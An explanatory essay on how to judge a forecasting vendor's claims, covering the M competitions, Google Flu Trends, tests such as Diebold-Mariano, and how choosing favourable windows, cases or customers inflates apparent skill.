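The M competitions, named after the forecasting scholar Spyros Makridakis, have tested thousands of methods against simple rules. *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* (Makridakis, Bonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes how the competitions began. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared about two dozen methods and found that one of the simplest was the most accurate. It was exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones, with an adjustment for the season. Many statisticians blamed the result on incompetence. Makridakis responded by opening the next test, on 1,001 data series, to anyone. The sophisticated methods again failed to beat the simple ones.

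In the second competition, five human forecasters predicted monthly figures for four companies, in real time, for two years. On average, three versions of exponential smoothing were more accurate than the forecasters were.

Some complex methods began to win in the fourth competition. The winner combined machine learning with traditional statistics, and the top 16 methods were on average almost 5% more accurate than a common benchmark. But *The M4 Competition* (2018) also reports that none of the six entries that used machine learning alone was more accurate than a benchmark that averaged several simple methods, and only one was more accurate than a seasonally adjusted persistence forecast.

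The fifth competition is the most useful guide to a vendor's claim, because it used real business data and attracted many entrants. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast Walmart's daily sales over 28 days. The forecasts covered 3,049 products in ten shops, along with totals by shop, state and type of product. The organisers scored them with a variant of the MASE that uses squared errors, and gave more weight to products that brought in more money.

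| Simple forecast | Teams that beat it | Teams that would have beaten it with their best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Seasonal persistence | 35.8% | 48.8% |
| Exponential smoothing | 7.5% | 12.2% |

Each team could make many attempts but had to choose one for the final scoring before it knew the results. The last column shows how the teams would have scored if each had chosen its best attempt. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that many teams chose badly because their own tests were misleading. When a vendor publishes the best of several versions after the results are in, it is reporting the same kind of figure as the last column.

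The middle column probably understates how well serious entrants did, because more than half the teams (2,939) submitted nothing after the practice phase. But even if all 415 teams that beat exponential smoothing were among the other 2,568, only 16% of that group would have beaten it. Most entrants probably had a reasonable background in statistics and computing, yet they did worse than a method available in almost every forecasting package, including free ones.

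The best teams still did much better than exponential smoothing. Of the 415 teams, 106 had errors more than 10% smaller, and the five prize-winners had errors more than 20% smaller. So a vendor's system could well be much better than a simple method, but the buyer needs to see a comparison.

Naive forecasts were harder to beat in financial markets. For a year, entrants in the sixth competition repeatedly forecast how 100 shares and exchange-traded funds would rank by their returns over the next four weeks. The benchmark gave every asset an equal chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues report in *The M6 Forecasting Competition* that fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat it, and that the winner's error was only about 2% smaller than the benchmark's.

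Companies' own forecasts often do no better than the competition entries. *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* cites a study by Steve Morlidge of 17,500 products in nine sets of data, in which 52% of the forecasts did not improve on a naive one. Only 5% of the products had average errors less than half the naive forecast's, and Morlidge took half as a practical limit on accuracy. A vendor who claims an error 70% below the naive forecast's on ordinary product sales is therefore claiming something very unusual, and a buyer might first check whether the system had access to the sales figures it was meant to predict.

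### Prediction markets and Google Flu Trends

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) asked in *Prediction Without Markets* how much prediction markets improve on simple statistical models. Their model of American football games used only home advantage and the teams' recent win-loss records. Their model of film takings used the number of screens showing a film and how often people searched for it online. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the markets' errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films.

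One objection is that football leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, so most games are close to coin tosses and no forecaster can do much better than another. Goel and colleagues tested this on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. In those games, the typical error was 13.0 points for the betting market TradeSports, 13.5 for the model based on win-loss records and 15.1 for a model based only on which team was at home. The market's error was still less than 4% smaller than the better model's.

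Astral Codex Ten accepts the figures but argues that they understate how well the markets did. Across all games, knowing the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and switching to the market reduced it by another 0.4. The second reduction is half the size of the first, which is a lot in a sport designed to be hard to predict. The film model was also a strong reference, since a film on thousands of screens tends to earn more than one on three screens. Beating such a model by 6% may take more insight than beating a guess that every film earns the average by 50%.

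Google Flu Trends is a clearer case of a sophisticated method losing to a simple one. From 2008, Google used how often people made certain searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks to arrive, so a good estimate for the current week would have been useful. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that a simple model using only the CDC's old figures and the time of year did better.

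| Estimate of current flu levels | Mean absolute error | Skill score against the CDC-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | −0.56 |
| Old CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.232 | +0.25 |

Google's estimates were much less accurate than the simple model's, yet adding them to that model reduced its error by a quarter. Part of the gain came from correcting Google's recent errors, which tended to persist from week to week. As with the official forecast at Ford, the less accurate method still contained useful information. Despite its skill score of −0.33, the vendor's system might likewise improve the growth rule's forecasts, but the buyer would have to test the combination on new quarters.

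### Small gains and weak references

A small gain over a naive forecast can be worth a great deal of money. Shops and factories hold spare stock in case demand exceeds their forecast, and the less accurate the forecast, the more they need. Suppose a retailer holds $200 million of spare stock and can reduce it in proportion to its forecast error. A skill score of 0.05 would free $10 million. *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* makes the same point about critical areas of a business, but adds that the gains in recent competitions required huge amounts of development and computing time. A small firm with $200,000 of spare stock would free only $10,000, which might not pay for the software.

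This defence works only if the gain is real and the reference is a good one. Armstrong says that researchers should test a method against reasonable alternatives, and a naive forecast can be an unreasonable one. For yes-or-no events, the easiest way to make a method look good is to compare it with always forecasting 50%. Suppose a system forecasts which of a company's customers will cancel their contracts in the next month, and 5% of them usually do. If its Brier score is 0.06, it would beat always forecasting 50%, which would score 0.25, but do worse than always forecasting 5%, which would score 0.0475.

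> Against always saying 50%: 1 − 0.06 / 0.25 = +0.76  
> Against always saying 5%: 1 − 0.06 / 0.0475 = −0.26

The fairest reference is usually the best simple forecast the buyer could have made for free. In the Walmart competition, 2,251 teams (41% of the field) beat persistence but lost to exponential smoothing. Each could have published a positive skill score against a naive forecast.

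## How much can a short run of results reveal?

Even if the vendor named the eight quarters before the first one began and would have published the result whatever happened, luck could still have produced the six wins.

### Counting wins

If the system is no better than management, each quarter is like a coin toss. Eight tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes, of which 28 have exactly six heads, 8 have seven and 1 has eight.

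> Chance of at least 6 wins in 8: (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 37 / 256 = 14.5%

A system with no advantage would match or beat the vendor's result about one time in seven. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as good less than 5% of the time. By that standard the vendor needed at least 7 wins, which luck alone produces 3.5% of the time.

A system with a true win rate of 75% would win 7 or more of 8 comparisons only 37% of the time, so a test that requires 7 wins would usually miss this large advantage. If a system wins 6 of 8, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run win rate runs from 35% to 97%.

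Statisticians call this a sign test. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, notes that it is exact for short periods only if each forecaster's errors are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Company forecasts often don't meet this condition. If a finance chief decides in January to forecast cautiously all year, that one decision may give the system several wins. If one coin toss decided each pair of quarters, the chance of at least six wins would rise from 14.5% to 31%.

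### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test that also uses the size of each win is the Diebold-Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a guide to software for comparing forecasts, set out how it works. The buyer from the previous section, who found average errors of 4% for the system and 6% for management, could apply it to these quarterly figures:

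| Quarter | Management's error (%) | System's error (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The last column contains the loss differences. "Loss" is whatever measure of error the buyer cares about. Here it is the absolute percentage error, though economists more often square the errors. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the differences should average zero over many quarters. The buyer wants to know whether an average of +2 is too far from zero to be luck.

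That depends on how much the differences vary. Their variance, the average squared distance from +2, is 6.25. Dividing the variance by the number of quarters and taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how far the average would typically differ from its long-run value by chance.

> Standard error: √(6.25 / 8) = 0.88  
> Test statistic: 2 / 0.88 = 2.26

With a large sample and two equally good forecasters, the statistic would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Here it is 2.26, so the vendor's lead appears significant.

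This standard error treats the quarters as unrelated, which is seldom right for forecasts made far ahead. If both forecasters work a year ahead, a jump in energy prices this spring will spoil the forecasts they have already made for each of the next few quarters. Neighbouring differences will then tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call serial correlation, and eight of them will contain less information than eight unrelated ones. For forecasts made *h* quarters ahead, the test therefore replaces the simple variance with:

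> γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance already calculated, and γ₁ measures how much differences one quarter apart move together. To find γ₁, the buyer subtracts the average from every difference, multiplies each result by the next one, adds up the products and divides by the number of quarters. γ₂ does the same for differences two quarters apart, and so on. Positive values of γ₁, γ₂ and later terms increase the standard error, which makes a given lead weaker evidence of skill. For forecasts made one quarter ahead, only γ₀ remains in the formula.

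### The correction for small samples

The threshold of 1.96 assumes that the buyer knows the variance well, and eight numbers can't supply that. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction with two parts. It multiplies the statistic by a factor that depends on the number of observations, *T*, and the horizon, *h*:

> √((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) / T) / T)

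The corrected test also takes its threshold from Student's t distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability because the variance is uncertain. For eight forecasts made one quarter ahead, the correction multiplies the statistic by √(7/8), or 0.94. The vendor's statistic falls from 2.26 to 2.12 and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.36, so the lead is no longer significant. Luck would produce a gap this large in either direction about 2% of the time under the original test and about 7% under the corrected one.

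For forecasts made one period ahead, the corrected test has a false-positive rate close to the intended one, but in short runs it often misses real differences. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) generated 10,000 artificial samples of eight pairs of errors and tested them at the 10% significance level, which is more lenient than the usual 5%. When the two forecasters were equally good, the test wrongly found a difference in 8.5% of samples. When one forecaster's errors had 12 times the variance of the other's, so that its typical miss was about three and a half times as large, the test found the difference in only 71% of samples. Few vendors claim an advantage that large.

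The test can break down altogether for forecasts made further ahead. If the figures in the table came from forecasts made two quarters ahead, the buyer would need γ₁, which is −3.25.

> Estimated variance: 6.25 + 2 × (−3.25) = −0.25

If the variance estimate is negative, the buyer can't take its square root to get a standard error. Harvey and colleagues got negative estimates in 4 to 7% of their samples of eight for forecasts two periods ahead, and in 18 to 28% for forecasts four periods ahead. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes any lead count as significant. Under that rule, a test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time gave them in roughly a third of the samples when the forecasts were four periods ahead.

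Even ten years of quarterly results may not be enough to show whether one set of forecasts is better than another. Shin and Schor compared professional economists' forecasts of American economic growth in the current quarter with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The difference was significant at the 5% level under both the original test (a statistic of 2.79) and the corrected one (2.76). It was not significant under four newer methods, which allow more fully for serial correlation and for the uncertainty in measuring it. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the newer methods when the results conflict, because the older tests produce too many false positives in short samples. Over the longer period from 1987 to 2016, the same comparison clearly favours the economists, so the newer methods' results for the shorter period don't mean that they had no skill.

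### One extreme quarter

The largest difference in the buyer's table is in quarter 4, when the system's forecast was 6 points closer than management's. In a hypothetical version of the table, the company launched a new product that quarter, and the system's error was 12 points larger than management's instead. The other seven quarters are unchanged.

> Average difference: (10 − 12) / 8 = −0.25

That one quarter turns the system's 2-point lead into a slight lead for management.

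One very large win doesn't make a short record strong evidence of skill, because it increases the standard error along with the average. If the forecasters tie in seven quarters and the system wins the eighth, the corrected statistic is exactly 1, whether the system wins by 5 points or by 500.

Ashley describes two models of the American wheat market that researchers had built, one using prices from Kansas City and the other prices from Chicago. Over 16 quarters, the Kansas City model's mean squared error in forecasting domestic consumption was 19% smaller, and a test suited to small samples gave a significance level between 0.3% and 3%. But both models had missed badly in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the Kansas City model's error was still 15% smaller, but the significance level was between 3% and 14%, with a median of 8%. Ashley concludes that a statistical result that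 seems too good to be true is probably not true.

A win count and an average can lead to different conclusions over a longer record too. In the spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters did better than a team of AI bots on 64% of 99 questions. If each question were a coin flip, the professionals would do at least that well about one time in 200. Yet the average scores were nearly equal, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In a test on the average gap, luck alone would give the professionals a lead at least that large about one time in four. The win count is good evidence that the professionals were closer more often, but someone whose losses were proportional to the size of each miss would have had little reason to prefer them.

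### How many questions it takes

The same tournament shows that a close contest takes many questions to settle. Metaculus calculates a head-to-head score, the average difference per question between the two teams' scores, which is negative when the bots do worse. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Because zero is well inside that interval, the score doesn't establish which team forecasts better.

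The interval extends 3.62 points on each side of the average, which for 99 questions is 1.984 standard errors. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard deviation, the typical spread from one question to another:

> Standard deviation: (3.62 / 1.984) × √99 = 18.15

On a typical question, then, the gap between the teams strayed from its average by more than 14 times the size of that average.

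The chance that a test will detect a real gap of a given size is its power. Researchers often plan for a power of 80%. The number of questions needed, at the 5% significance level, is approximately:

> Questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / true gap)²

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 places the expected result far enough beyond it to succeed 80% of the time.

> True gap of 1.25 points: (2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions  
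> True gap of 5 points: (2.8 × 18.15 / 5)² ≈ 100 questions

The number of questions needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting one a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many questions. The tournament was about the right size to detect a gap of 5 points. If the professionals' true lead was 1.25 points, the tournament had only about a 10% chance of detecting it, so Metaculus is right to warn that its result "should not be confused with a tie". Confirming a lead that small would take about 17 tournaments of the same size.

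The vendor's lead is larger relative to its spread. If the system's true advantage is 2 points and the differences vary as much as those in the table, the corrected test needs about 16 quarters for 80% power. If the true advantage is 1 point, it needs about 58 quarters, or more than 14 years. The company's managers and the vendor's system would probably both change in that time.

Ashley similarly found, by simulating pairs of economic forecasts, that it usually takes more than 100 observations for a 20% reduction in mean squared error to be statistically significant. A reduction of that size makes the typical miss about 11% smaller. With 10 observations and unrelated errors, one forecaster's error variance must be 3.2 times the other's for the difference to be significant.

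The required ratio is lower when the same events surprise both forecasters. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, a ratio of 1.7 is enough with 10 observations. This is an advantage of scoring both forecasters on the same quarters. A strike that cuts revenue by 10% may ruin both forecasts, but it hardly changes the difference between them. Comparing the system's error this year with management's error last year would lose this advantage.

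### Eighty forecasts that are worth fifteen

A vendor with only eight quarters to compare can get more results by forecasting each of the company's 10 product lines separately. That makes 80 forecasts, but they aren't 80 independent tests. If customers cut their spending and management is slow to notice, management's forecasts may be too high for every line that quarter, and the vendor's system may be more accurate on all 10 for that one reason.

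The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose the quarters are independent of one another, and that within a quarter the loss differences for any two of the *m* lines have a correlation of ρ. Then:

> Effective sample size = total forecasts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)  
> With a correlation of 0.5: 80 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 14.5

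The 80 forecasts provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. They would provide as much as 80 if they were uncorrelated, but only as much as 8 if they were perfectly correlated, because every line would repeat the same result.

Splitting the revenue into more product lines hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, each quarter counts as at most two independent forecasts, however many product lines there are. A vendor with a thousand product lines and eight quarters would have 8,000 forecasts but an effective sample size just under 16.

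The vendor might report that its system was closer in 52 of 80 cases, or 65%. A system with no advantage would do at least as well by chance about one time in 200 if the cases are independent, but about one time in eight if the wins are correlated at 0.5 within each quarter. With the same correlation within each week, the 78 forecasts for six vehicle lines in Ford's prediction market would carry about as much information as 22 independent forecasts.

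Buyers rarely know the correlation, and eight quarters are too few to estimate it well. A cautious buyer can avoid estimating it by averaging the 10 differences within each quarter and testing the eight averages. One of the newer methods in Shin and Schor's software similarly divides the whole period into blocks and treats each block's average as a single observation.

Tournament questions can overlap too. Two questions about when a company will list its shares may both depend on one decision by its board. The estimate of 1,650 questions assumes no overlap, so the real number could be higher.

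### Luck in small tournaments

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are especially hard to judge from a few cases. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) points out that an earlier study of AI forecasters used only 30 questions, which limited its statistical power. To show how much luck matters, Lu cites a simulation in which the worse of two forecasters won 24% of 50-question tournaments.

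The simulation comes from Metaculus' 2023 article *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. It drew outcomes for 1,000 invented events with known probabilities and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. One imaginary forecaster always stated the true probability. Others added random errors to the logarithm of the true odds, so a given error changed a forecast of 50% by more percentage points than a forecast of 95%. The forecaster with the lower log score won. This score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

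The forecaster in Lu's example was wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average. Lu calls this a "50 percent noise level", but the original figure is 0.5, the standard deviation of the errors in log odds. An error of 0.5 in log odds turns a true probability of 50% into a forecast of 62% or 38%. This forecaster still beat a perfect opponent, which no real forecaster is, about a quarter of the time. A forecaster with errors twice as large beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question tournaments.

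A reader of the article suggested a check that needs no simulation. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while the other always says 55%. The forecaster who says 55% is worse but gets the better score whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 events and still 8% with 201. With nine events, about as many as the vendor's quarters, it is 38%.

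Luck matters even more when many people enter. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. In two-person contests, a contestant whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 about three times in four. Aldous then simulated tournaments with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The very best never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

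The best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants did worse on average, but their scores varied more. If every event has a 50% chance, someone who always says 50% gets a total squared error of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random for each question will average 26, but has about a 15% chance of finishing below 25. With a couple of hundred such contestants, some will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

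The effect is weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. In a field with typical errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, although the winner was still often not one of the very best. Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and are often wrong in the same direction. The simulation therefore can't show how often the best forecaster loses a real tournament. But given its results, a vendor whose system finished first among 300 entrants on 100 questions can't assume that the system was the most accurate, even if nobody chose the questions to suit it.

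## What happens when the winner chooses the period?

Luck alone would produce at least six wins in eight quarters about one time in seven, but that figure applies only if someone chose the eight quarters in advance. Suppose instead that the vendor decides what to publish after running its system alongside a customer's managers for four years.

Sixteen quarters contain nine windows of eight consecutive quarters, eight windows of nine, and so on up to one window of sixteen, for a total of 45. If the vendor also forecasts five product lines at two lead times, and can compare its forecasts with either management's or consultants' using any of three error measures, it has 45 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 2,700 possible comparisons. It can publish any of them, or wait for another quarter's data and check again.

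A team can choose a favorable period without acting in bad faith. A marketing team might leave out the first year because the software was still new, and the last two quarters because the customer had just bought a rival. Both reasons may be sound, but the team would probably not have looked for them if those periods had gone well.

### The chance that some window looks good

If each window has a probability *p* of looking good by luck, and the *k* windows are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is:

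> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  
> Five windows, p = 14.5%: 1 − 0.855⁵ = 54%  
> Twenty windows, p = 14.5%: 1 − 0.855²⁰ = 96%

Windows from different customers come closest to being independent. If a vendor has 20 customers and its system forecasts no better than their managers, it should still expect about three customers to see at least six wins in eight quarters. It could then publish three truthful case studies. More extreme results are harder to find by searching through customers. The chance that at least one of the 20 would see eight wins out of eight by luck is only 7.5%.

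Windows from the same customer overlap, so they give the vendor fewer chances of a favourable result than the same number of independent windows would. Moving an eight-quarter window forward by one quarter replaces only one result, so the number of wins changes by at most one. Sixteen coin tosses can fall in 65,536 ways, and in 26,059 of them at least one of the nine eight-toss windows has six or more heads. The vendor therefore has a 40% chance of finding a favourable window. Nine independent windows would give it a 75% chance, so the nine overlapping ones are worth only about three independent ones.

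The vendor would have the same 40% chance if it checked the latest eight quarters at the end of each quarter and issued a press release the first time the count reached six, without ever going back through older results.

Some of the other choices add even less. Switching from absolute to squared errors can't change a win count, because the smaller error is still smaller when squared, though it can change which forecaster has the lower average error. The 2,700 comparisons are therefore equivalent to far fewer independent ones, but a reader can't tell how many from the published result alone.

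### Tests that allow for the search

Economists face this problem whenever they test a model on past data. They fit the model to the earlier data, score its forecasts on the rest, and have to choose the date that separates the two. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out what happens when researchers choose the date that most favours their model.

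They considered a model that adds one useless predictor to a simpler benchmark. If researchers try every date between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and report the best result, a test at the 5% level will wrongly favour the larger model 15% of the time. With five useless predictors, the figure is nearly 22%. Overlap between the windows again keeps these figures down. The data may contain hundreds of possible dates, but three independent tests at the 5% level would be enough to produce about the same 15%.

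False findings are most likely when the data are split late, leaving only a short period for scoring, while real predictive ability is easiest to detect when the split is early. The short, recent windows that vendors tend to publish are therefore the worst choice both for avoiding false findings and for detecting real ability.

Hansen and Timmermann's remedy is to run the test from every possible date and hold the smallest p-value (the probability that luck would produce a result at least as strong) to a stricter standard. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level.

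They tried this on American share returns from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the gap in interest rates between riskier and safer corporate bonds. Researchers would often have found that it significantly improved on a constant forecast if they began scoring it between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if they began earlier or later. The smallest p-value across more than 800 starting months was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. A second model, based on dividends, had a smallest p-value below 0.1%, which remained significant after the correction.

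Researchers also choose how much past data a model learns from. Exchange-rate researchers have used anything from 93 months (about 8 years) to 104 quarters (26 years). Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated researchers who had 200 observations and reported whichever length gave the most significant result. Tests at the 5% level then gave false positives 17.5 to 25.3% of the time. Trying only five lengths raised the rate above 13%.

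Rossi and Inoue's correction either compares the strongest result across all lengths with a higher threshold or averages the results. They also worry about the opposite mistake, in which a researcher tries a single arbitrary length and misses predictive ability that other lengths would reveal. When they re-examined models of exchange rates, allowing for the search strengthened the evidence for the models. Trying more lengths finds more genuine predictive ability as well as more lucky results, and a proper correction keeps some of that benefit.

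Searching across methods is a larger problem, because there is no limit to how many someone can try. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, illustrates this with a newsletter scam. The sender tells half of a large mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who received the correct forecast. If the list starts with 10,240 people, 40 of them will receive eight correct forecasts in a row and might pay for a ninth.

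White's reality check tests whether the best of many methods beats a benchmark by more than the best of many useless methods would. In its most practical version, a computer builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one. Using blocks preserves any tendency for good and bad periods to cluster. In each artificial history, the computer takes each method's average lead over the benchmark and subtracts that method's average lead in the real history, so that every method behaves as if it had no true advantage. It then records the largest result. The real winner's lead is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 95% of the recorded results.

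The test is hard to apply because it needs the forecasts of every method tried, including those of other people whose failures influenced the choice. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White took 26 rules for trading on past share prices from an earlier study and expanded the set to represent the wider universe from which such rules come. They then tested it on 100 years of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. This was possible because anyone can program such rules, but an outsider can't rebuild the abandoned versions of a vendor's private system.

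In *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, Giacomini and Rossi (2010) allow for the possibility that relative accuracy really does change over time. One forecaster may be better in calm years and the other in recessions, and an average over the whole record would hide this. Their fluctuation test slides a window along the record and calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic at each position. Because it checks every position, it needs a higher threshold for significance than a test of one fixed period. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 2.8 instead of 1.96 when the window covers half the record. A vendor who says that its system has pulled ahead in the past two years could use this test to support the claim. Krueger's published software for the test requires only the two forecasters' losses in each period and the window length.

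The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons tried. It is too strict when windows overlap, but it works for any kind of search.

| Correction | What the winner may have chosen | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Anything | The number of comparisons tried |
| Hansen and Timmermann | The date when scoring starts | The data and the model, to rerun it from every date |
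| Rossi and Inoue | How much past data the model learns from | The data and the model, to rerun it with every length |
| White | The best of many methods | The forecasts of every method tried |
| Giacomini and Rossi | A good stretch within a longer record | Both forecasters' losses over the whole record |

A buyer who knows only "6 of 8" can't use any of these methods. If the vendor supplied all 16 quarters, the buyer could allow for the choice of dates, although 16 observations are few for a method designed for long records. The buyer would still need to allow for the choice of customer. If the vendor disclosed that it had 20 customers, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.25%. Even eight wins out of eight would not meet that threshold, because the p-value would be 0.39%.

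### Funds that start in private

The fund industry is one of the few places where we can see how selected winners perform afterwards. An investment company can start several small funds with its own money, run them privately for a few years and then open only some of them to the public. The private results of the funds it opens become their track record.

Suppose a company starts 10 funds whose managers have no skill, and luck typically moves each fund's return about 10 percentage points above or below the market's over the trial period. On average, the best of the 10 will beat the market by about 15 points. The company can then close the other nine and advertise that one.

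In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that American funds in private incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. Once they opened to the public, they attracted more new money than other funds but no longer outperformed them.

Selection is the obvious explanation for the decline, but part of it could also come from growth, since a fund that suddenly has far more money to invest may find it harder to buy shares without pushing up their prices. Either way, the private results were a poor guide to what outside investors would earn. Evans also found that dropping each fund's early years removed the bias, while leaving out small funds didn't. The equivalent for a forecasting system is to ignore the published window and ask for results from every quarter since.

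### Choosing cases by how they turned out

A window can be a set of selected events instead of a continuous stretch of time. Vendors and journalists often pick the forecasts that preceded a crash or a surprise success, since those are the cases people care about. This selection can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one, even if every forecast is on record.

Suppose a company's revenue grows by 2% in 38 of 40 quarters and falls by 10% in the other two. Management always forecasts 2% growth, and an alarmist system always forecasts a 10% fall.

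> Average error in the two bad quarters: system 0 points, management 12 points  
> Average error in all 40 quarters: system 11.4 points, management 0.6 points

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the forecaster's dilemma. An extreme outcome is rarely the most likely one, so good forecasters rarely predict it. The harder a quantity is to predict, the closer good forecasts stay to the average, and the worse those forecasts look when someone scores them only on extreme outcomes. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way has a reason to exaggerate the chance of extremes.

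Choosing cases by something known in advance doesn't cause this problem. A vendor could fairly report its results for all the quarters that followed a rise in interest rates, provided it hadn't tried many such conditions. It could not fairly report only those in which revenue then collapsed.

Lerch and colleagues discuss scores that give more weight to extreme outcomes while still counting every case. In the example, a buyer could score the probability each forecaster gave to a 10% fall for each of the 40 quarters. An alarmist who always said 100% would have a Brier score of 0.95, while someone who always said 5% would score 0.0475 (lower is better). The second forecaster would not have called either collapse, but would have estimated how often collapses happen much more accurately.

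In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They found support for this in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, where those who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

Suppose that none of 100 economists can tell when a boom is coming. Ninety are cautious and predict one in 2% of years, and the other ten are reckless and predict one in half of all years. When a boom arrives, about two cautious economists and five reckless ones will have predicted it. A newspaper that interviews an economist who predicted the boom will therefore probably pick a reckless one.

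This depends on the numbers. If the cautious economists could predict 10% of the booms that occurred, they would make nine of the 14 correct calls. A correct extreme forecast therefore counts against a forecaster mainly when such events are very hard to foresee and some people predict them constantly. The forecaster's other predictions would show whether the correct call reflected skill, but reports of a famous call usually omit them.

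### From $35 to $2 million

In mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* passed on two claims from people who run AI forecasting companies. The founder of Preseen said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Someone at FutureSearch said its portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author heard these stories around a prediction-market conference, where founders whose AIs had lost money would have had less reason to share their results.

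Selection alone is nevertheless a poor explanation for the first claim, because the gain is so large. The money grew about 57,000-fold (the essay rounds this up to 100,000). If 57,000 people each started with $35, or about $2 million in total, and bet at prices that exactly matched the true probabilities, they would on average still have about $2 million in total at the end. On average, then, at most one of them could have turned $35 into $2 million. Each person's chance of doing so is therefore at most 1 in 57,000, whatever strategy they use, and trading fees make it lower.

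This limit lets us account for the traders nobody heard about. If 100 traders without skill had tried, the chance that at least one would reach $2 million would be below 0.2%. With 5,000 traders, it would still be below 9%. Such a result would be likely by luck only if tens of thousands of traders had all risked nearly everything they had.

Smaller gains are much weaker evidence of skill. The Currency's *why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*, a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes an injured line cook in Detroit who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a sports strategy developed with AI's help. The newspaper checked this against his account records. A 20-fold gain can happen by luck up to 5% of the time, so among a few hundred people betting aggressively, a dozen could make such a gain by luck.

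The calculation for the $35 account depends on the founder's description being complete. If he had added $10,000 along the way, the gain would be about 200-fold, and the upper limit on the chance of getting it by luck would be about 1 in 200. If he had opened 50 accounts and described only the best, the chance of seeing such a gain by luck would be up to 50 times higher. Astral Codex Ten accepts the founder's description but doesn't publish any account records.

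Even a complete account would not show how the AI made the money. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited transcript of a 2026 interview, FutureSearch's chief executive Dan Schwarz says that AI systems making money on Polymarket, a rival exchange, mostly don't do it by predicting better. Some quote prices to both buyers and sellers and keep the difference. Others exploit prices that are inconsistent with each other, or trade on news before the price has moved. Someone who made $2 million in these ways would have a real advantage, but it would help little in forecasting a company's revenue.

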